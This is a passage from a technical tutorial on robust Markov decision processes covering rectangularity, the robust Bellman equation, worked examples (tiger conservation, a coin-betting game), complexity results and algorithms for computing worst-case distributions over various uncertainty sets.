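Rectangularity makes the two sides equal. Nature can start at the last layer and work backwards, picking the worst distribution at every state-action pair. None of these choices restricts the others, so the result is a single kernel that is worst from every next state at once. It is also available whatever p nature picks at s. The later minimum therefore becomes $W(s')$:

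$$W(s)=\min_{p}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

Without rectangularity, the recursion can understate the worst-case value. Suppose a process earns a reward of 1 if it passes two stages. It passes the first with probability $\theta$ and the second with probability $1-\theta$, and nature chooses a single $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest expected reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The recursion takes the worst case at each stage separately and gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which no allowed value of $\theta$ produces. The value 0.04 would be correct if nature could choose the two probabilities independently.

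The distributions for different actions at s are independent too, so the remaining minimum moves inside the average over actions:

$$W(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,W(s')\Big].$$

An average is never larger than its largest term, so the planner loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest bracket. Doing this at every state, from the last layer backwards, gives the robust Bellman equation. In its discounted form it is

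$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^*(s')\Big\}.$$

Moving the minimum inside the average over actions requires nature to choose separately for each action. Under a looser form of rectangularity, where only the choices at different states are independent, the optimal policies may all be randomized, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes.

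### Why the equation has one solution

With an infinite horizon, the planner has to solve the robust Bellman equation for $V^*$, as in an ordinary discounted MDP. Let $L$ be the operator that maps any function $V$ on the states to the right-hand side of this equation, with $V$ in place of $V^*$. Iyengar proves that $L$ is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two functions reduces the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was.

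Let U and V be two functions that differ by at most $\delta$ at every state. Their averages under any one distribution p also differ by at most $\delta$. Now take the p in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ that gives V its lowest average. Then

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')U(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')U(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\delta\;=\;\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')+\delta.$$

The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so the two minima differ by at most $\delta$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the difference to $\gamma\delta$, and adding the same reward to both leaves it unchanged. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it, for the same reason that taking the minimum over distributions could not. Hence

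$$\max_s|LU(s)-LV(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Robust value iteration finds it by starting from any function and applying $L$ repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

### Why a deterministic stationary policy is optimal

Proving that the solution $V^*$ is the worst-case value requires two inequalities in addition to the contraction argument, one for the planner and one for nature.

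Let $d(s)$ be an action that attains the maximum in the equation at s. Whatever distribution p nature picks from $\mathcal P(s,d(s))$,

$$V^*(s)\;\le\;r(s,d(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^*(s').$$

The same inequality applies to each $V^*(s')$, then to the states after that, and so on. After n steps the right-hand side is the expected reward so far plus a remainder of order $\gamma^n$, which vanishes as n grows. A planner who always plays d therefore earns at least $V^*(s)$ on average from every state s.

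Now let nature use, at every pair, a distribution $p^*$ that attains the minimum. Then for every action a,

$$V^*(s)\;\ge\;r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p^*(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

Repeating this step shows that no policy has a value above $V^*(s)$ against $p^*$, even if it randomizes or depends on the whole history. No policy can therefore guarantee more than $V^*$, and the policy d guarantees $V^*$. It is deterministic, and it is stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step.

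Only nature's half of this proof uses rectangularity, because the worst distributions, chosen separately at each pair, must together form a kernel in the set. If nature's choices at different pairs are linked, a planner can still solve the equation by using, for each pair, the set of all distributions possible there. The resulting guarantee is valid but may be too pessimistic, like the 0.04 in the two-stage example.

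The proof also shows that the planner would gain nothing if nature committed to a kernel first. No policy achieves more than $V^*$ under the fixed kernel $p^*$, so the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over kernels doesn't affect the value. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this perfect duality.

### A tiger population

In an example from the infra-Bayesian literature, a conservation group knows whether a local tiger population survives. Each year the group either manages the population with anti-poaching measures or does nothing and spends its money elsewhere. If it manages the population, the probability of extinction that year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure. The probability is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%, so the uncertainty set allows any value from 0.08 to 0.2. The set is rectangular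 because only one of the two actions has an uncertain extinction probability.

The losses here are illustrative: 1 for each year after extinction, 0.2 for a year of managing and 0 for a year of doing nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9. The switch from rewards to losses means that the planner now minimizes and nature maximizes. Extinction is permanent, so the extinct state has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the group always manages, the value V of the surviving state satisfies

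$$V=0.2+0.9\,(0.06\times10+0.94\,V),$$

so V = 0.74/0.154 ≈ 4.81. If the group never manages and the extinction probability is always p, then

$$V=0.9\,\big(10p+(1-p)V\big),\qquad V=\frac{9p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

This is 4.19 at p = 0.08 and 6.43 at p = 0.2. A group that trusts the low estimate does nothing, while one that plans for the worst case chooses to manage.

The robust Bellman equation considers both actions at once:

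$$V=\min\Big\{0.2+0.9\,(0.6+0.94V),\ \ 0.9\max_{0.08\le p\le0.2}\big[10p+(1-p)V\big]\Big\}.$$

Extinction is worse than survival, so nature picks p = 0.2. At V = 4.81, the worst-case loss is 4.81 for managing and 5.26 for doing nothing, so V = 4.81 solves the equation and managing is optimal. The 5.26 is lower than 6.43 because it is the loss from doing nothing for one year and managing from then on.

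The choice reverses at p ≈ 0.103, so a planner need not be very cautious to prefer managing. A planner who used the midpoint of the interval, 0.14, would expect a loss of 5.58 from never managing and would also manage. If the true probability is 0.08, the group loses 0.62 more by managing than by never managing. If it is 0.2, the group would lose 1.62 more by never managing.

Robust value iteration reaches the same answer without solving the equation by hand. The table starts with both values at zero. The middle columns give the value of each action in the surviving state, and the smaller of the two becomes that state's new value.

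| Round | Extinct | Manage | Do nothing, worst case | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.254 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.731 | 0.815 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.23 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 4.75 | 5.21 | 4.75 |

In round 3, for example, managing has value 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 1.9 + 0.94 × 0.18) ≈ 0.455, and doing nothing has value 0.9 × (0.2 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.472.

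The values in round k are also the worst-case losses over a horizon of k years. Managing adds 0.2 to the loss and lowers the worst-case risk of extinction by 0.14, so it is worthwhile only if the value of the extinct state exceeds that of the surviving state by at least 0.2/(0.9 × 0.14) ≈ 1.59. That gap is 1 after the first round and 1.72 after the second, so the group should do nothing when one or two years remain and manage when three or more remain.

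The policy stops changing long before the values converge. After $k$ rounds the extinct state's value is too low by $10\times0.9^k$, which is about 0.05 after 50 rounds. Nilim and El Ghaoui stop iterating when every value changes by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\gamma)$ in a round. If the planner solves nature's problem exactly in each round, every value is then within $\varepsilon/2$ of the solution. In this example, that takes 73 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

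### What the guarantee covers

A robust policy's guarantee holds for every kernel in the set, and also when nature changes the kernel from step to step or reacts to the history, because the planner's half of the proof allows a new kernel at every step. But the guarantee covers only the expected loss. A group that always manages still loses its tigers within ten years with probability $1-0.94^{10}$, or about 46%.

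The guarantee can fail if the true kernel lies outside the set, though not every error matters. If the extinction probability without management is really 0.3, a group that always manages never faces that risk, so its expected loss is still 4.81. That loss does depend on the extinction probability under management, which the model treats as exactly 0.06. If the true figure is 0.12, the expected loss rises to 1.28/0.208 ≈ 6.15. If, in addition, the true probability without management is 0.08, the cautious policy has an expected loss nearly 2 higher than doing nothing.

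The damage is limited if the true kernel is close to the set. Suppose that at every state-action pair the true distribution is within total variation distance $\rho$ of an allowed one, so that no event's probability differs by more than $\rho$. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest values of $V^*$. The expected value of the next state is then at most $\rho R$ worse than the planner allowed for. Adding this up over all steps with discounting, the policy's loss exceeds the guarantee by at most

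$$\frac{\gamma\,\rho\,R}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the tiger example, $\rho=0.06$ and R = 5.19, so the bound is about 2.8. The actual excess, 1.35, is smaller because the error does no further harm once the tigers are extinct. Even a small error can matter when the discount factor is close to 1, since the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and R can grow at the same rate. *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, by Mastin and Jaillet, derives bounds in terms of the same distance for ordinary planning, where the planner treats an estimated kernel as exact and the system follows a different one.

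A planner can guard against such errors by enlarging the set, but this can change the policy. If the group allows for an extinction probability of up to 0.14 under management, the worst-case loss of always managing rises to 6.46. That is slightly more than the 6.43 for never managing, so the robust policy is to do nothing.

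## What nature may know, remember and coordinate

A robust MDP is a zero-sum game between the planner and nature, and the form of the uncertainty set determines some of the rules. The sets in the last section let nature choose a separate distribution for every state-action pair, as if it saw the planner's action first. Other sets make nature choose before the planner acts, or tie its choice at one state to its choices at other states. A betting game shows how much these rules matter. The planner again maximizes reward.

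A player bets on heads or tails and earns 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise. The coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, which nature picks to be either 0.1 or 0.9 (illustrative numbers). As an MDP, the game has one betting state with two actions. Betting on heads leads to a winning state with probability $\theta$, and betting on tails leads there with probability $1-\theta$. The next toss starts from the betting state again.

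If the set is state-action rectangular, nature can use the 0.1 coin against a bet on heads and the 0.9 coin against a bet on tails. Every bet then wins with probability 0.1, and choosing the bet at random doesn't help. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this case as a turn-based game. The planner chooses an action a at a state s. Nature then chooses a distribution from $\mathcal P(s,a)$ at the position (s,a), and chance draws the next state.

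### When nature must choose before the bet

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced a looser condition in 2013. An uncertainty set is state rectangular if

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P(s),$$

where each member of $\mathcal P(s)$ lists a next-state distribution for every action at s. Nature still chooses independently at different states, but its choices for the actions of one state may be linked. If nature must use the same coin for both bets, the set at the betting state has only two members. One makes heads win with probability 0.1 and tails with probability 0.9, and the other does the reverse.

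As in matching pennies, the player does best to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which wins half the time against either coin. A player who always bets the same way can guarantee a winning probability of only 0.1, so randomizing raises the guarantee by 0.4.

The robust Bellman equation for these sets is

$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

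The minimum stays outside the average over actions because a single p applies to all of them. This corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, in which nature may know the planner's probabilities but not the action the planner draws. Such games go back to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953.

The optimal probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, where the optimal policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$. If nature's choice at a state has d degrees of freedom, the planner needs to mix at most d + 1 actions there. The coin has one degree of freedom, so the player mixes two bets.

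The order of moves can also matter. If nature had to reveal its coin before the bet, the player would bet on the likelier side and win with probability 0.9, compared with the 0.5 that the player can guarantee by committing first. If nature may use any coin with $\theta$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the order no longer matters, because nature can pick a fair coin and limit the player to 0.5 either way.

More generally, the order makes no difference if the planner can randomize and the set is state rectangular, compact and convex. At each state, the expression in the Bellman equation is linear in the action probabilities and in p, so a minimax theorem applies, and rectangularity allows the results to be combined across states. The usual minimax theorems do not apply directly to the total discounted reward because it is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. State-action rectangular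 sets do not need to be convex because nature can choose its worst reply to each action separately.

### The value of memory

Now suppose nature picks one of the two coins before the first toss and must keep it. The player bets at random on the first toss and wins with probability 0.5. On the second toss the player bets on whichever side came up first. This bet wins if the two tosses agree, which happens with probability

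$$\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2=0.81+0.01=0.82$$

for either coin. The player therefore guarantees 1.32 over two tosses, compared with 1 without memory.

No policy can guarantee more than 1.32 expected wins over the first two tosses. If a fair draw decided which coin to use, no policy could win with probability above 0.5 on the first toss or 0.82 on the second, so its average over the two coins would be at most 1.32. Its worst case cannot exceed that average. With more tosses, the player can bet on whichever side has come up more often. After three tosses, this bet wins with probability about 0.878, which approaches 0.9 over a long run.

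If nature can change coins, it can use the 0.9 coin first and the 0.1 coin second, and copying the first toss then wins with probability only 0.18. The player should bet at random every time against such an opponent. The table gives the guaranteed reward on each toss under the best policy.

| What nature may do | First toss | Second toss | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a coin after seeing each bet | 0.1 | 0.1 | Any |
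| Pick a coin before each bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bet at random |
| Keep one of the two coins | 0.5 | 0.82 | Bet at random, then copy |
| Keep one coin with any $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bet at random |

In the last row, nature keeps the same coin throughout, but memory doesn't help the player because the coin is fair and its past tosses don't help predict the next one. The same is true if nature draws one of the two biased coins afresh before each toss, since the results are indistinguishable from a fair coin's. If nature draws one of the biased coins once and keeps it, the tosses tend to agree and the player can learn from them.

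Distributionally robust MDPs, in which nature chooses a probability distribution over kernels, show the same contrast. If the process draws a new kernel at every step and the planner never sees it, only the average kernel matters. Grand-Clément shows that the problem then reduces to a state-rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of these averages, provided that nature chooses independently at different states and the set of averages is convex and compact. If the process instead draws one kernel and keeps it, the planner can gain by learning which one it is, but finding the best policy is NP-hard even with two equally likely kernels.

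### Static and adaptive nature

A static nature commits to one kernel before the first step, while an adaptive nature may choose again at every step, depending on what has happened so far. Li and Shapiro (2025, *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov decision processes*) call the corresponding problems the static and game formulations and study how rectangularity connects them.

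If the planner's policy is stationary and the set is state rectangular and compact, a nature that adapts can do no more harm than one that doesn't. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions at $s$ are the members of $\mathcal P(s)$, and an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state. The result holds even if the set is not convex. In the coin game, a player who always bets at random wins half the time whether or not nature changes coins.

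Adapting can therefore help nature only by preventing the planner from learning. If the set is also convex, a static nature can make learning useless by committing to a kernel against which no policy earns more than the worst-case value. Static and adaptive nature then give the same worst-case value. For state-action rectangular sets, this holds even without convexity.

What an adaptive nature sees before it chooses determines which links in the set still constrain it. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases:

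- If nature sees the current state and action, it can use any distribution that the set allows for that pair. The problem is then the same as for the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains the original one.
- If nature sees the state but not the action, links between actions still bind it, but links between states do not. The original set can be replaced by the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it.
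- If nature must choose a whole kernel before seeing the state, links between states bind it as well.

When states are linked, adapting can help nature even against a planner with no decisions to make. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a two-state process earns 1 whenever it stays in its current state. Nature chooses the probability $\lambda$ of moving to the first state next, which must be the same from both states. An adaptive nature can force a change of state at every step by alternating between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so the total reward is zero. A static nature must keep one $\lambda$. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best choice is about 0.47, and the total reward is still about 4.99.

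Whether a set is rectangular also depends on how the planner defines the states. In the coin game, every toss starts from the same state, so a coin that nature keeps for every toss is a static choice from a state-rectangular set. In a layered MDP, each toss has its own state, so keeping the same coin links the states and the set is not rectangular. A planner who applies the robust Bellman equation to the layered version ignores this link and lets nature change coins between tosses.

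Robust MDPs correspond less closely to stochastic games when rewards are averaged over the long run. Optimal strategies in simultaneous games may depend on the opponent's past choices, but nature in a static robust MDP cannot react to the agent's past choices. Results about average rewards in such games therefore do not carry over directly.

### Factor-based sets

One way to link many states while keeping the problem manageable is to build all the transition distributions from a few unknown ingredients. In a factor-based set, also called r-rectangular, every kernel has the form

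$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Nature picks each factor $w_i$, a distribution over next states, from a set $\mathcal W_i$ independently of the other factors. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and nonnegative, and they sum to 1. If two state-action pairs put weight on the same factor, an error in that factor affects both.

Suppose the reward depends only on the current state and action. The expected value of the next state is then

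$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,V(s').$$

Nature minimizes this by giving each factor the lowest average of V that $\mathcal W_i$ allows. Because the weights are never negative, the same choice is worst for every state and action. Nature would gain nothing by choosing separately for each state-action pair, so the links between pairs do not raise the worst-case value. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) uses this structure to evaluate a policy by solving an MDP in which nature is the decision maker and the factors are the states.

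The argument fails if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose the next state in the coin game is the result of the toss, and the player is paid if it matches the bet. The coin is then a single factor, the distribution $(\theta,1-\theta)$, and both bets put all their weight on it. But a low $\theta$ is worst for a bet on heads and a high $\theta$ is worst for a bet on tails, so making both bets face the same $\theta$ raises what the player can guarantee from 0.1 to 0.5. In an ordinary MDP one could replace such a reward by its average for each state and action, but here that average depends on nature's choice.

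With rewards of this kind, memory can help even if the set is convex. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one factor, which can be any distribution over the two states. The best stationary policy guarantees an average of −1/3 per step. Another policy observes which state came up after the first step and, from the third step onward, bets that this state is the likelier one. It guarantees −1/4 on each of those later steps.

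*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that neither state rectangularity nor factor-based rectangularity includes the other. A factor can link different states, which state rectangularity forbids. Independent factors with fixed nonnegative weights cannot make one action's chance of success rise exactly as another's falls, but a state-rectangular set can, as in the version of the coin game with winning and losing states.

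### Which sets the Bellman equation can handle

Researchers have proposed several other kinds of linked sets, each with its own proof that some version of the Bellman equation works or fails. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove more generally that a compact convex set must be state rectangular for the Bellman equation to give the correct worst-case value of every stationary policy under all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions.

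A one-step example, with a discount factor of zero and a random starting state, shows the main idea. The Bellman equation minimizes the reward at each state separately, but nature must use a single kernel from the set for all states. The two minimums are equal only if one kernel attains the minimum at every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this condition simultaneous solvability.

If the condition holds for all rewards, every linear function of the kernel has the same minimum over the original set as over the product of its parts at the different states. Two compact convex sets with the same minima for all linear functions are identical, so the original set must be that product. The last section's two-stage process fails the condition because its success probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which makes $\theta=0.2$ worst at one stage and $\theta=0.8$ worst at the other.

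Without convexity, the theorem implies only that the convex hull of the set must be state rectangular, not the set itself. For example, the four corners of a square and its center do not form a product, but the Bellman equation for evaluating a policy still works because the center is never the only minimizer of a linear function.

The theorem allows rewards to depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the Bellman equation also works for factor-based sets and several others, but it then gives each set the same values as the smallest rectangular set containing it. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that for such sets "non-rectangularity appears useless".

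Rectangularity also affects whether a single policy can be optimal from every starting distribution. Without it, nature's worst-case kernel may depend on where the process begins, and so may the best policy. Grand-Clément proves that among compact convex sets of kernels, only state-rectangular ones guarantee such a policy for all rewards and discount factors.

### Complexity without rectangularity

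Robust value iteration finds a near-optimal policy for rectangular sets in polynomial time under standard assumptions, but even finding the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard for general sets. A proof by Goh and coauthors, which Grand-Clément adapts, shows how links between states make this hard.

In one example, a process moves along the edges of a directed graph with n nodes, and there are no actions to choose. Nature sets the transition probabilities, but the probabilities of the moves into each node must sum to 1, so nature can't choose them independently at each node. The process starts at one node and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so nature tries to delay each return.

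The constraint keeps the average return time at n steps or fewer. With discounting, nature also prefers a certain delay of n steps to a random delay with the same average. The total reward is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and nature attains this only if the process always takes exactly n steps to return. That is possible only if the graph has a cycle that visits every node once. With four nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, such a cycle gives a total reward of 2.91, while a cycle through only three of them gives 3.69. An algorithm that could compute nature's minimum would reveal whether the graph has a cycle through all its nodes, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

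According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), policy evaluation is strongly NP-hard even if the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can even approximate a policy's worst-case value to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

When rewards depend on the next state, evaluation is hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément gives a proof that he found with ChatGPT. Nature picks one distribution over the nodes of an undirected graph, and every next node is drawn from it, whatever the current node. The process earns 1 unless an edge joins the current node to the next one. If nature spreads the probability evenly over k nodes that are all joined to one another, the process earns a reward only when a node repeats, which happens with probability 1/k. A theorem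 of Motzkin and Straus implies that nature can do no better than use the largest such group. Computing the worst case therefore gives the size of that group, which is NP-hard to find.

These results concern the hardest cases, and some useful sets avoid them. Suppose the planner has an estimated kernel $\hat P$ and limits the total error over all states and actions:

$$\sum_{s,a,s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\beta.$$

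This set is not rectangular, because error that nature uses at one pair is no longer available at another. It is an $L_p$-bounded set with p = 1. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to $L_p$-bounded sets. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating a policy in the $L_1$ case.

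The uncertainty set can be split into infinitely many state-action rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget $\beta$ among the state-action pairs. Within each rectangular set, nature may use up to the assigned amount at each pair. Nature then has to find the most harmful division. The algorithm evaluates a given policy, which is easier than finding the best one.

### Is rectangularity too conservative?

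The main objection to rectangular sets is that they allow every error to be as bad as possible at the same time. Suppose a process earns 1 if it passes ten stages, each with an estimated success probability of 0.95. The estimated chance of passing them all is about 0.60. Let nature lower the success probabilities by a total of 0.1. It does the most damage by using the whole amount at one stage, which gives 0.85 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.54. The smallest rectangular set that contains these possibilities lets every stage fall to 0.85 at once, so the worst case drops to 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

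This can change decisions. A planner offered a guaranteed reward of 0.3 instead would take it under the rectangular set but not under the shared budget. The errors at all ten stages are also very unlikely to be extreme together if they come from independent data. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too high by more than some margin, the chance that all ten exceed their margins is about $10^{-16}$.

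State rectangularity is a partial remedy. Ou and Bi note that it generally gives less conservative solutions than state-action rectangularity, because nature must commit before it sees the action. It raises the guarantee in the coin game from 0.1 to 0.5, but it does not help with the ten stages, where the links are between states.

The strongest argument for rectangular sets is that they are sometimes the correct model. If conditions can change between steps, or an opponent can respond to the current state, nature can do its worst at each stage and 0.20 is the right answer. A planner who assumed a shared budget would then have no valid guarantee.

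Grand-Clément and colleagues offer a different defense. If the Bellman equation is correct for a linked set, a rectangular set gives the same values, so the links do not reduce the pessimism. This result does not cover the shared budget, because the equation is incorrect for it, and its worst case of 0.54 is far from 0.20. A planner could therefore still use less cautious sets with other algorithms, which Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge exist.

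## Building the uncertainty set and computing a robust policy

A planner who accepts a rectangular uncertainty set still has to decide its shape and size. The shape also determines how much work robust value iteration takes, because in every round the planner must solve nature's problem at each state-action pair:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s').$$

Suppose an action leads to three possible next states with values 10, 6 and 2. The planner's best estimate of their probabilities, called the nominal distribution $\hat p$, is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the expected value is 7.2. The table shows the worst case for this action under five common uncertainty sets. The numbers are illustrative.

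| Set | Size | Worst distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for each probability | ±0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 6.4 |
| $L_1$ ball | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 5.6 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.08 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 5.92 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.16 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 5.95 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 6.0 |

### How nature finds the worst distribution

An $L_1$ ball contains every distribution with $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\psi$. Moving probability from one state to another counts twice in this sum, so a radius of 0.4 lets nature move 0.2. (This is also a total variation ball of radius 0.2, since total variation distance is half the $L_1$ distance.) Nature lowers the expectation most by moving probability from the best state to the worst, which here lowers it by 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. If the best state runs out of probability, nature continues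 with the next best. The planner only has to sort the next states by value, which takes about $S\log S$ operations.

With interval sets, finding the worst case also requires only sorting the states by value. Nature first gives every state its lowest allowed probability, here (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst state gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middle state gets the remaining 0.1.

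A Kullback-Leibler ball limits the relative entropy, $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$. To find the worst distribution, attach a multiplier $\lambda>0$ to this constraint and minimize

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\lambda\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}-\rho\Big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the minimizer is $p(s')\propto\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$. Nature therefore changes every probability a little, by a factor that depends on the state's value. Substituting this distribution back leaves a problem with one variable, however many states there are:

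$$\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is concave in $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the maximum. Each trial value of $\lambda$ takes one pass over the next states. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 8.2.

The worst case over the chi-squared ball, $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')\le\rho$, often has an explicit solution. Nature multiplies each probability by a factor that is linear in the next state's value, and the worst expectation is the nominal one minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$, where Var is the variance of the next state's value under $\hat p$. Here that gives $7.2-\sqrt{0.16\times9.76}\approx5.95$. If the formula makes some probability negative, the planner must set it to zero and solve again for the rest.

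In a Wasserstein ball, moving probability between two states uses more of the budget the farther apart they are. Suppose the best state is at distance 1 from the middle one and distance 4 from the worst. Moving probability from the best state to the middle one lowers the value by 4 per unit of distance, while moving it to the worst lowers the value by only 2. Nature therefore uses its whole budget on the shorter move. This set also has a one-variable dual, but each trial value requires comparing all pairs of states, which takes about $S^2$ operations.

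The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls in the table are the largest that standard inequalities guarantee will fit inside the $L_1$ ball. An $L_1$ ball lets nature assign probability to next states that have zero nominal probability. Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls rule this out, so these two suit a planner who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

### When the actions share one budget

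State-rectangular sets need more work, because nature's choices for different actions are linked and the planner may have to randomize. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, treat sets in which the changes to all actions at a state share a budget $\kappa$:

$$\sum_a d_a(p_a,\hat p_a)\le\kappa .$$

Their algorithm guesses a value $\theta$ for the state and checks whether nature can keep the planner from getting more than $\theta$. Nature has to lower the value of every action to at most $\theta$, since otherwise the planner would choose an action that is still worth more. The algorithm finds the smallest change that does this for each action, then adds up the changes and compares the total with $\kappa$. It raises or lowers $\theta$ based on the result and repeats.

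We can add to the example a second action with nominal probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which give an expectation of 6.8. We ignore rewards and discounting. If the two actions share an $L_1$ budget of 0.4, lowering either action's expectation by 1 uses 0.25. Lowering both expectations to 6.2 uses the whole budget, 0.25 for the first action and 0.15 for the second. The state's value is therefore 6.2, which the planner guarantees by choosing each action half the time. If each action had its own budget of 0.4, the planner could guarantee only 5.6.

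A round of ordinary value iteration takes about $AS^2$ operations. If we ignore factors that depend on the required accuracy, Ho and colleagues' method takes $AS^2\log S$ for weighted $L_1$ sets, compared with $AS^3\log S$ for the best earlier method. The figure is $AS^2\log A$ for Kullback-Leibler sets and $AS^3$ for weighted $L_2$ sets, which include chi-squared sets as a special case.

In full runs of robust value iteration on random MDPs with a discount factor of 0.99, the new algorithm took 104 seconds with 100 states, 100 actions and $L_1$ sets. The fastest of three commercial solvers took 16,941 seconds, and an earlier specialized method took 4,241. With 100 states, 10 actions and Kullback-Leibler sets, the new algorithm took 160 seconds and a commercial solver took 11,914. But the earlier specialized method was faster than the new algorithm on all 15 standard $L_1$ benchmark problems,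 probably because actions in many of them have only a few possible next states. The gap was largest on a taxi-routing problem, where the earlier method took 31 seconds and the new algorithm took 560.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration needs more rounds as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the first round changes no value by more than 1, a bound in Grand-Clément's lecture notes guarantees values within 0.01 of the solution after 922 rounds. The guarantee for the resulting policy is weaker, because a small error in the values can lead to a slightly wrong action at every step. If the values are within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, a policy that is optimal for them may fall short of the optimum by up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.98 here.

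Policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, can need far fewer rounds than value iteration. In the tiger example, the algorithm starts with the policy of never managing the population, which has a worst-case loss of 6.43. Managing for one year and then stopping would lower this to 6.18, so the algorithm switches to managing. The new policy has a worst-case loss of 4.81. No switch improves it, so the algorithm stops. Value iteration needed 73 rounds to get its values accurate to within 0.005.

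Each round of policy iteration takes more computation, though, because the planner has to solve nature's MDP to evaluate the policy. The basic convergence bound is also no better than for value iteration. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for intervals and similar sets. If the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for state-action rectangular $L_\infty$ sets, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the model, no matter how many digits its probabilities have. These robust MDPs include turn-based stochastic games as a special case.

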